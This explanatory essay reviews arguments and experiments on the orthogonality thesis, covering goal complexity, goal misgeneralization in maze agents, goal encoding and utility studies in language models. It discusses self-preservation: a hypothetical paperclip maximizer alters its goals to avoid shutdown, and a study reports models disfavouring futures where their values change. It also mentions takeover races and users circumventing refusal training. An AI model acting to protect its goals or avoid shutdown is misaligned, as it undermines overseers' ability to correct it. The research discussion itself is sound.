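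Arbital also argues from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be wrong. Arbital admits that this reasoning would equally support the possibility of intelligent minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter compared the argument to saying that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many whole numbers.

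Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expressed surprise in the comments that others were 99% confident in the thesis. He suggested that a system might need to do extra work to make its many internal processes serve a complex goal. If it gave only a billionth of its storage to the goal, for example, the goal could guide its behaviour only in broad terms. The extra work would favour simple goals, which is the opposite of what Villarreal predicts.

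The disadvantage might also be small. Christiano considered two projects racing to take over the world, where the productivity of each typically varies by a factor of two. A project with a 5% disadvantage would still win about 48% of the time. So even if the strong form is false, this could have little effect on which goals prevail.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

In 2024, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that intelligence and goals are neither independent nor bound to converge. She reads the strong form of the thesis as a claim about description length:

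$$K(\text{agent})\approx K(\text{intelligence})+K(\text{goal})+c$$

Here *K* is again the length of the shortest program, and *c* is a constant. If this is right, a designer can combine any planner with any goal, and the resulting program need only be about as long as the two parts together. Taylor contrasts this with a "diagonality thesis", based on the philosopher Nick Land's work, in which all final goals converge on one point as intelligence increases. Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that goals tend to change as intelligence increases but don't all converge. Her rough guess is that the true relationship is 3 degrees away from diagonal, though she says it is unclear what that number would measure.

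Taylor's argument about ontology is the closest to the objection about knowledge. A utility function is easiest to state in terms of some ontology, and more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies. She concludes that intelligence and utility functions will be correlated, because both are connected to ontology. She says paperclips seem most relevant to agents of roughly human intelligence, since a much less intelligent agent might have no concept of a paperclip, and a much more intelligent one might find the concept an unnatural way to group things.

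She adds that a goal takes fewer bits to describe if it reuses something already in the mind. For example, an agent that understands the world through certain algebraic structures could value those structures with few extra bits. If each extra bit in a mind's description halved the chance that training would produce it, a goal that took 20 more bits would be about a million times less likely. But an engineer who wanted a paperclip maximizer could supply those 20 bits.

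Taylor thinks the content of an agent's goals will change as well as their representation, because nobody has found a satisfactory way to carry an old utility function into a new ontology. Ideally, the new ontology would add detail to the old one and keep all its relations. Changes in physics haven't worked like that, so she thinks any translation will involve some "warping". An agent could choose the translation with the least warping, but it would first have to choose how to measure warping, and she considers that choice more like a preference than something rationality can settle.

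One commenter thought that the lack of a solution so far was very weak evidence that none exists, and Taylor says she would change her mind if someone found a solution. Later work on natural latents gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that certain concepts must have counterparts in any model that explains the same data. If the choice between translations really is a preference, a designer could also build that preference in. Two equally intelligent machines could then keep different versions of the same old goal, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

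Taylor also argues that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching what it does. This is a general version of Petersen's point about the coin. Suppose an agent gives each world *w* a probability *P*(*w*) and each outcome *o* a value *U*(*o*), and let [*e*(*w*)] be 1 if some statement *e* is true in *w* and 0 if it is false. Now give a second agent

$$P'(w)=\frac{P(w)\,(1+[e(w)])}{Z},\qquad U'(o,w)=\frac{U(o)}{1+[e(w)]}$$

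where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second agent gives double weight to worlds where *e* is true, and half the value to whatever happens in them. The two changes cancel out, so both agents always choose the same action. Taylor infers that values are unlikely to be independent of intelligence, because beliefs clearly aren't. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and the reply to Petersen, that an agent's predictions also reveal its beliefs, applies here too.

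Another argument uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Simple programs bet on which statements are true, and the prices of their bets become the algorithm's probabilities. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from its axioms, so it could settle on many different probabilities for them. Its probabilities still become more consistent with each other over time. Taylor imagines adding symbols for how good each outcome is. The algorithm would then revise its estimates of how good outcomes are as it computed more, without having to reach one particular answer.

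This is a clear model of an agent whose goal changes because it thinks for longer. The goal can change because the agent starts with an unfinished idea of what is good. If its designers had defined the goal as the number of digits of pi stored in a certain memory, thinking for longer would improve its estimate of that number but wouldn't change the goal.

Obliqueness doesn't imply complexity either. Taylor says that more intelligent agents notice more symmetries between the things they value and adjust their values to match. For example, someone might stop caring whether a copy of them contained the same atoms, as long as its atoms were arranged the same way. Dropping that distinction makes their goal simpler, as Ngo predicts in his compression argument.

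### Goals under competition

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted in April 2026, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace builds on Taylor's argument but expects change in a definite direction. The writer grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but disputes that simple, arbitrary goals are a plausible result when agents learn, modify themselves and compete. In that setting, lumpenspace expects the winners to be agents that value intelligence itself.

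The argument is that a paperclip maximizer has extra work to do, while its rivals can pursue power directly. It has to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent through large changes in ontology, keep valuing paperclips after learning that it does so only because of an accident of training, and refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. According to lumpenspace, having to translate constantly between physics and "paperclip" could make it lose a ruthless competition.

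Even a small disadvantage in growth would matter if the competition lasted long enough. Suppose two agents start with equal resources. One doubles its resources every year, and the other, a paperclip maximizer, grows by a factor of 1.98, which is 1% less. After 10 years the paperclip maximizer still has about 90% as much as its rival (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). After 1,000 years it has less than a twenty-thousandth as much.

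But the tax might not be a fixed percentage. If the agent can translate its goal with a procedure of fixed length, that procedure takes up a negligible share of the agent's storage as the agent grows. The agent also needn't use the concept of a paperclip often, because while it competes it can gather resources exactly as its rivals do and put off making most of its paperclips.

lumpenspace accepts that an agent can be curious without valuing curiosity for its own sake, but argues that competition also tests whether its motives survive reflection and surprises. That may be a real disadvantage for an agent that is unsure what it wants. It is less clear why reflection would weaken a goal that the agent understands well, since learning where a desire came from doesn't automatically remove it.

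Competition also doesn't have to favour intelligence. One reader pointed out that ants are very successful, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few clever ones. Another suggested that one agent might find it fairly easy to take control of everything, which would end the competition. lumpenspace considers this the strongest objection and replies that such an agent would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and deal with new problems. In the comments, lumpenspace cited the British Empire as a dominant power that remained inventive for a time but eventually fell apart. These problems would give the agent a reason to stay intelligent, but its goal could still be to make paperclips. Selection would resume only if parts of the system broke away with goals of their own.

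Another reader objected that the orthogonality thesis was never about which minds competition produces. Even its strong form is about how hard it would be to design an agent with a given goal if you understood minds deeply. This reader thought it trivially true that competition makes some goals more likely than others. The objection is a fair defence of the thesis, but the forecast about competition could still be right. If it is, though, the winning goal will be something like "become more intelligent", which isn't obviously complex.

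### Values that evolved with intelligence

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues more directly that intelligence and complex values go together. He says that value systems became more complex as evolution produced more intelligent organisms. He calls the parts of such a system "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. More recently evolved selectors tend to act earlier, so an animal that can imagine pain can avoid a thorn bush without touching it.

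If animals avoid pain and bitter tastes for their own sake, these aversions make their final goals more complex. But evolution added them over many generations. An animal that learns where the thorn bushes are doesn't acquire a new final goal, and an engineer could give a machine better vision or more memory without giving it new final goals.

Heylighen also claims that real-world intelligence needs a complex set of values. According to Dung, critics need to establish this kind of claim, because refuting the thesis means showing that some abilities require particular goals. Heylighen appeals to the frame problem, which he describes as the impossibility of examining everything that might matter. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. No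 computer could check them all against a utility function, so an agent needs a way to pick out what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks values provide it.

Chess is a poor example for the objection that intelligent agents need increasingly complex goals, because programs play it extremely well with the simple goal of winning. They estimate how promising a position is instead of examining every sequence of moves. Those estimates may be very complicated, but they are beliefs about how to win, and they can all serve one simple final goal.

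He also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models. They learn from human writing, in which facts and values are mixed together, and they generate each word based on what would plausibly come next. He says a model asked to maximize paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in ordinary human thinking would lead to that suggestion.

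But Heylighen also says that these models get their goals from their users. Developers have to train them to refuse criminals and terrorists, and users can sometimes get around that training. If a model can use the same knowledge to help a doctor or a bomb-maker, its abilities aren't tied very closely to one set of values. The values it absorbed may make some requests less likely to succeed, but this tendency doesn't limit which combinations of abilities and goals are possible.

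### Agents that change their goals on purpose

As Bostrom allowed, an agent might also change its goal because other agents care what that goal is. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses this possibility to separate two versions of the thesis, "strong" and "weak", though it uses these words differently from Arbital. In the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in any environment. The weak version requires only that more or less any such pair be compatible in some environment.

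In one story, a paperclip maximizer realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it divides the weight equally among paperclips, what the programmers want and the flourishing of humanity. Each change makes sense under the goal it has at the time, because it expects other agents to treat it better as a result. This works only if other agents can at least partly observe its goal.

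Miller and colleagues think an agent much more powerful than everything around it would have no reason to change its goals in this way, while one with a few powerful neighbours would probably make some changes. In an extremely competitive environment, they expect agents to give up nearly all of their original goals. Suppose agents meet in pairs every day, and those that put more weight on being good partners get more resources. If agents with slightly less than the others die, each agent has to keep raising that weight until it gives almost no weight to paperclips. The agents could avoid this by agreeing on a limit, but each would have a reason to cheat.

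These changes don't depend on any problem with the concept of a paperclip, and they don't consistently make goals more complex. The paperclip maximizer's goal becomes more complex when it adds other people's wishes, but in the extreme case the survivors may all converge on one goal that is good for survival. Whether a goal becomes more complex depends on the agent's neighbours as well as its intelligence.

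Häggström considers what would happen if an agent reflected on its final goal without this kind of pressure. He responds to Müller and Cannon, who doubt that a superintelligence could think about ethics better than people do and still pursue a goal like making paperclips. They suggest that defenders of the usual argument must think such a machine couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can think about anything that people can, and the last because an AI's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve. He isn't sure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal, but he expects it to revise that goal rarely, if ever, outside special bargaining situations.

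In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI tells a paperclip maximizer to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as large as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If it refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. The maximizer works out which choice leads to more paperclips, and changes its goal. Häggström notes that resisting this kind of blackmail might be rational under some decision theories.

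He also imagines an agent's goal changing over time and asks which goals the agent could eventually settle on. Following a suggestion by Armstrong, he says that if the orthogonality thesis is true, the agent could settle on almost any goal. If there is one true morality that every superintelligence would discover and obey, it could settle on only one. The number of possible final goals could also be somewhere in between, or the agent might never settle on one.

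If all useful knowledge made a goal more complex, as Villarreal argues, an agent's goal would keep changing for as long as the agent learned anything useful. Ngo's argument implies that agents would end up with one of a small set of very simple goals. On Taylor's view, an agent could end up with many different goals, but is unlikely to keep the one it started with. If an agent can translate its old goal without changing which outcomes it prefers, the goal stays the same, however much its representation changes.

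### Which versions the objection threatens

People often confuse these versions of the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports polls asking readers what the thesis implies about intelligence and goals. In one small poll, 14 of 16 chose the answer that there is no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also points out that Bostrom expects a relationship, since he thinks simple goals would be easier to build into an AI. Programmers could also create a relationship if nearly all of them wanted their machines to be friendly.

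The same argument can refute one version of the thesis but not another. A commenter on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* thought the thesis was false because some goals don't fit into a world model that is too simple. That does refute the claim that intelligence and goals are completely independent, but Bostrom's caveat about memory had already allowed for it.

| Version | What it claims | What the objection about knowledge would have to show |
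|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's thesis | More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal | That highly intelligent agents can't have simple goals |
| Armstrong's restricted thesis | Highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that is usable and doesn't refer to their own intelligence | The same, including for machines that keep the goal separate from the part that learns |
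| The commenter's restatement | If one agent can have a goal, a much more intelligent agent can have it too | That some goals available to simple agents are impossible for intelligent ones |
| Arbital's strong form | Pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it | That keeping a simple goal while learning takes extra work, beyond what an agent paid to achieve it would do |
| The weak version from Miller and colleagues | For more or less any pair of intelligence and goal, some environment allows it | That simple goals and high intelligence are incompatible in every environment |
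| The strong version from Miller and colleagues | Every environment allows more or less any such pair | That learning rules out simple goals in at least one environment |
| Complete independence | An agent's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals | Only that learning makes some goals more likely than others |

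## Evidence from trained AI systems and from comparisons across minds

Experiments on existing AI systems can show whether their goals become more complex, simpler or just different as the systems become more capable, though they can't show what every possible superintelligence would want. This evidence matters most for the weaker version of the objection, which says only that intelligent agents tend not to have simple goals.

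Many of the relevant studies measure coherence, which is easy to confuse with simplicity. An agent's choices are coherent if a single ranking of outcomes can explain them all. A machine that always prefers more paperclips is coherent, and so is a collector who always follows a price list with 500 unrelated entries, but the collector's ranking takes far longer to describe. The complexity of a goal's content is the length of that description, using the same language for every agent we compare. The complexity of the goal's encoding depends on the agent's own concepts and on how much of its internal machinery represents the goal.

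Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat goal complexity as a separate property of AI agents, alongside autonomy, efficacy and generality. They use the four properties to compare systems such as the Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars. They classify agents but don't test whether goal complexity rises with the other three properties.

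### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents this way on simple video games, then changed the games to see what the agents had learned to pursue. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

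Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. To decide whether it has a goal at all, they compare two explanations of the path *τ* that it takes. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function, and the other treats it as a device that follows fixed rules. They count a case as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

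$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

so that the path is more probable if the agent has a goal.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a follow-up study, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could later find them anywhere in a level.

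Langosco and colleagues also ran two experiments in mazes. In one, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. In the other, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

The cheese example in *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*, where the cheese turns white and the agent goes after yellow objects, seems to blend these two experiments. In one, an agent trained to find cheese learned to go to a location. In the other, an agent trained to find a line learned to follow a colour. Neither experiment used white cheese. The colour result supports Villarreal's point that an agent's goal can differ from what its designers reward. But the agents learned nothing between training and testing, so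 the result doesn't show that knowledge changes a goal. Following the colour and following the shape had earned the same reward in training, and the test showed which one the agent had learned.

In another game, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. They seemed to want keys for their own sake, although keys were useful only for opening chests. The agents' goal differed from the intended one but was no harder to describe.

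Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked more closely at the yellow line by training over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze. In each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training levels. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. When the line was green, many chose it and others still chose the gem, though most agents navigated well.

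The agents' apparent preference for shape was mostly a preference for a colour channel. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to find the line through the green channel tended to choose a green line, and one that used the red channel tended to choose the gem. "Go to the yellow thing" is a simple goal in human terms, but the goal the network learned didn't quite match it.

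These results fit the orthogonality thesis on a very small scale, because agents with the same training and about the same ability ended up with different goals by chance. But the agents were all about equally simple, so the experiments can't show what would happen to their goals if they became much more intelligent. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, often because they depend on simpler features. This is a reason to expect simple goals from training, but it differs from Ngo's claim that goals become simpler as intelligence increases.

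### A cheese signal inside a network

An agent's behaviour in a maze shows roughly what its goal is, but not how the agent encodes it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze.

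The researchers first tested the network on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It chose the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths split, they could predict its choice 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even when they controlled for path length. They concluded that the network had at least two goals and that the maze affected which one it pursued.

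About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of the channels, the high numbers followed the location of the cheese. To test whether this signal affected the network's moves, the researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with those from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

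They then raised one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network, in a single channel. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked towards the spot that the number represented. Editing all 11 channels steered the agent slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also carry information about where the cheese is.

Mini and colleagues call this retargeting the agent, but it is unclear whether they changed its goal. The channels represent where the cheese is, so the agent may still have wanted cheese but had a false belief about its location. Similarly, a commuter who is told that the station has moved will walk somewhere else but still want to catch a train. To change the goal, the researchers would have to make the agent pursue something else even when it could tell where the cheese was.

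The experiment shows that the size of a goal's encoding is a poor measure of the goal's complexity. Eight bits are enough to pick out one square in a 16-by-16 grid. The network spreads this information over at least 11 channels of 256 numbers each, or 2,816 numbers, yet its goal is still just to reach the cheese or the corner. A larger network might use more or fewer channels to represent the same goal.

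### Goals inside language models

Language models can take on many different goals, because a user can state a new one in each prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on grids with walls, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text, and it made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

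The researchers also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. Before the model reasoned about its move, its activity held more information about the layout and moves further ahead. Afterwards, it held more about the next move. The representation changed a great deal within this single decision, even though the user's instruction stayed the same.

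Like the agents that hoarded keys, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes went for keys it didn't need. When it needed a key to get through a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. It might have wanted keys as well as the goal square, or it might have assumed that a key in a maze must be there for a reason. Using a probe to find the key's location in the network wouldn't show which explanation is right, or prove that the model uses that information.

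Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, went further by moving a goal from one context to another. They studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model that writes computer code, as it worked through lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They found 122 "goal heads" that carry a representation of the next task. (An attention head is a component that lets a model use information from earlier in the text.)

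They fed this representation into a separate run of the model and had it describe the coming task in English. About 60% of the descriptions were right when the representation came from the end of the previous line. More than 90% were right when it came from the indentation, three steps before the code for the task began. They also transplanted the representation from a Python program into a C++ one. The model then carried out the same task in C++ in up to 96% of cases, although it had to write quite different code. A second language model scored these results and gave credit for partial matches, so some successes may have been incomplete.

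The encoding was again redundant. The model still did most of its tasks when the researchers stopped only the 122 goal heads from reading the task description, and also when they instead blocked nearly all the other heads in its upper layers. Its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked a wider set of 250 heads. The number of goal heads depends on the test, so we can't measure a goal's complexity just by counting them.

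Sen Sharma and colleagues think the model keeps rereading its instructions, compares them with what it has written so far, and works out what is left to do, rather than carrying its goal forward from one word to the next. This is close to Totschnig's view of a goal as a written instruction that the machine has to interpret. If a more capable model interpreted the same instructions differently, its behaviour could change. But the goals in this study are tasks from a user, which the model may pursue only as a means to something else or out of habit. The study doesn't identify a final goal, and its main results come from one model, so it can't show whether goals change as models improve.

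### Preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared 23 language models of different sizes and abilities. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then looked for a utility function that could explain the answers.

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². To predict a choice between *x* and *y*, they compare the gap between the two means with the amount of randomness:

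$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}},\qquad \text{probability of choosing } x=\Phi(z)$$

The function Φ converts *z* into a probability using the normal distribution. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Probes also predicted utilities from internal activity more accurately in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the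 option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

None of this shows whether the models' goals became simpler or more complex. A ranking of 500 outcomes can be free of cycles whether it is simple or complex. An arbitrary ranking can take about 3,770 bits to describe (log₂ 500!), while ranking the outcomes by how many paperclips they contain takes very few bits once we know the number in each. Better probe results show that utilities became easier to read from the network, but their encoding may not have become shorter.

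One result does suggest a way to measure complexity. When Mazeika and colleagues asked about different amounts of the same good, such as numbers of lives saved, a short formula often fitted the answers very well:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

Here *N* is the amount, and *a* and *b* are constants for each good. On this formula, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10. Two constants for each good can replace a long list of separate utilities. If the choices of larger models took longer formulas to describe, with the same outcomes and allowance for error, this would be evidence that their goals were more complex.

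Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which would fit the idea that intelligence pushes goals in one direction, but they suspect the cause is overlapping training data. Larger models also ranked futures lower if their own preferences had reversed in them, as we would expect if intelligent agents protect their goals. This was only a stated preference, and the researchers say it doesn't show that the models actively resist changes to their values.

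A ranking is a final goal only if it guides what the agent does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the forced choices, and a utility function predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. That outcome was sometimes high in the model's ranking and sometimes low.

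The models showed no sign of working harder for the outcomes they preferred, as they would have if the rankings had motivated them. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece of work was for chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the researchers urged them to make an effort.

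When the prize would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the models' work over work for a competition with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. So the models didn't ignore what the prize was for, which counts against the objection that they didn't believe in the sponsor. They may have learned in training to avoid helping with harm, without having any general tendency to work for what they rank highly.

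Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found less coherence when they asked language models to estimate the amount a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $10 for a mug and $4 for a pen, receiving $6 should make them indifferent to swapping the mug for the pen. The models' answers departed from this pattern, and the researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. The findings don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because the models were judging somebody else's preferences. They do show that a model can consistently judge which of two things is better without being consistent about how much better it is.

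### Failures on harder tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured coherence by looking at mistakes. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by doing something different each time. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a model whose errors come entirely from variance scores 1.

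Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When a model attempted the same question several times, its longer attempts were also less consistent than its shorter ones, but about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it tended to rise with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that takes steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the right point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

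A model can therefore become more reliable while its error-incoherence rises. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40, of which 25% is variance. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.04 has a total error of 0.06, of which 67% is variance. The larger model varies less between attempts but is less coherent by this measure.

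*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, argues that the everyday meaning of "incoherent" makes the paper's finding sound more reassuring than it is, because a powerful AI that almost never failed could still get a very high incoherence score. The post also points out that error-incoherence fell with model size for Gemma 3 on four of five groups of questions. It adds that the small networks that imitated an optimizer missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong goal.

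One of the study's researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another reply in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* defended the study on the grounds that developers work to reduce total error, so we still need to know what a very capable system's remaining failures will be like. An AI that secretly pursued its own goal would fail consistently, which would count as bias in the study.

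That defence is reasonable, but the measure is weak evidence about goals. An archer who wants only to hit the centre of the target may still miss in every direction, so high variance in results can occur even when the goal is simple and stable.

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different kinds of coherence, so the first can find that larger models are more coherent while the second finds that they sometimes are not. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues allow for random variation in each answer and test whether the overall pattern fits a ranking. Suppose a model prefers *x* to *y* 70% of the time, *y* to *z* 70% of the time and *x* to *z* 85% of the time. This pattern fits their formula almost perfectly if the variances are equal, even though the model contradicts its usual preference between *x* and *y* 30% of the time. In the second, Hägele and colleagues measure the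 variation that this formula allows for, but only as a share of the model's errors.

The two studies disagree more about what to expect from future systems. Mazeika and colleagues think that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, while Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to come mostly from inconsistency. Zhou and Ackerman found that the utilities they measured didn't affect how well models worked, which makes Mazeika and colleagues' claim look weaker. But their experiment was about motivation, not how models fail, so it doesn't establish Hägele and colleagues' claim.

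### People's judgements about animals, organizations and machines

*The Hot Mess of AI* takes its name from an idea that one of its researchers had tested earlier with a survey. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, and asked 14 scientists he knew to help test this. Four listed 60 well-known machine learning models, living things, people and organizations. Five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody ranked both, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis.

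Within each group (living creatures, organizations and machines), one set of raters ranked entities as less coherent when the other raters considered them more intelligent. Machine learning models also seemed far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence, so intelligence can't be the only thing that affects coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot study and acknowledges that its raters were few and had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. He also suggests that clever behaviour may look incoherent to people who don't understand it. A crow, for example, might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we can explain less of its behaviour.

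To judge coherence, raters had to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour matched a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the later study argued that the first two criteria make people think of an agent with a specific, well-defined goal. This would explain why a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. A company with many complicated goals could get a low rank even if it pursued all of them efficiently.

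If the commenter is right, the survey may have partly measured how complex people think an entity's goals are. It would then be the only one of these comparisons that directly supports the objection, since people seem to think that smarter entities have more complex goals. But it would still be a survey of opinions, and it compares creatures that differ in much more than intelligence. A person has a different body, social life and evolutionary history from a sea anemone, and any of these could explain why people have more goals. To attribute the difference to knowledge, we would need to compare minds that differ in little besides what they know.

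Less coherent agents may also be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein estimates an agent's effective ability by multiplying its total ability by the fraction that it uses coherently. An agent with an ability of 100 that uses half of it coherently scores 50, while one with an ability of 1,000 that uses a fifth of it coherently scores 200. By Bostrom's definition of intelligence, the second agent could be much more intelligent despite being less coherent.

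### The missing experiment

| Study | What it measured | Whether it compared levels of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Which goal an agent's behaviour fits | No |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Which object agents choose, and the colour channel behind the choice | No, they mainly varied the random seed and the objects |
| Mini and colleagues | The encoding of the cheese's location, and its effect on behaviour | No |
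| Arghal and colleagues | Behaviour, and the encoding of positions and plans | No |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | The encoding of the next task, and its effect on behaviour | No, the main results are for one model |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Coherence of stated choices | Yes |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Coherence of stated choices, and whether preferred outcomes improve work | Not systematically |
| Hägele and colleagues | Consistency of errors | Yes |
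| Sohl-Dickstein | Opinions about coherence, possibly mixed with complexity | Yes, as judged by people |

The studies that compared levels of ability measured coherence, and those that examined how a system encodes its goal mostly held its ability constant. The experiments with networks that imitated an optimizer come closest to doing both, because the researchers trained one simple goal into networks of increasing size. The larger networks pursued it more accurately, which mildly supports Bostrom's thesis. But those networks learned only the steps they were imitating, so making them larger didn't give them the wider knowledge that the objection is about.

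A better experiment would train agents of increasing ability to pursue the same goal, such as collecting coins, in a simulated world with a lot to discover. To avoid the mistake in CoinRun, the researchers would have to vary the coins' positions, colours and surroundings during training. They would also need many agents of each size, since a different random seed can produce a different goal. Five sizes with 50 seeds each would give 250 agents. The researchers could measure ability separately by rewarding each agent for achieving other goals and testing how well it did.

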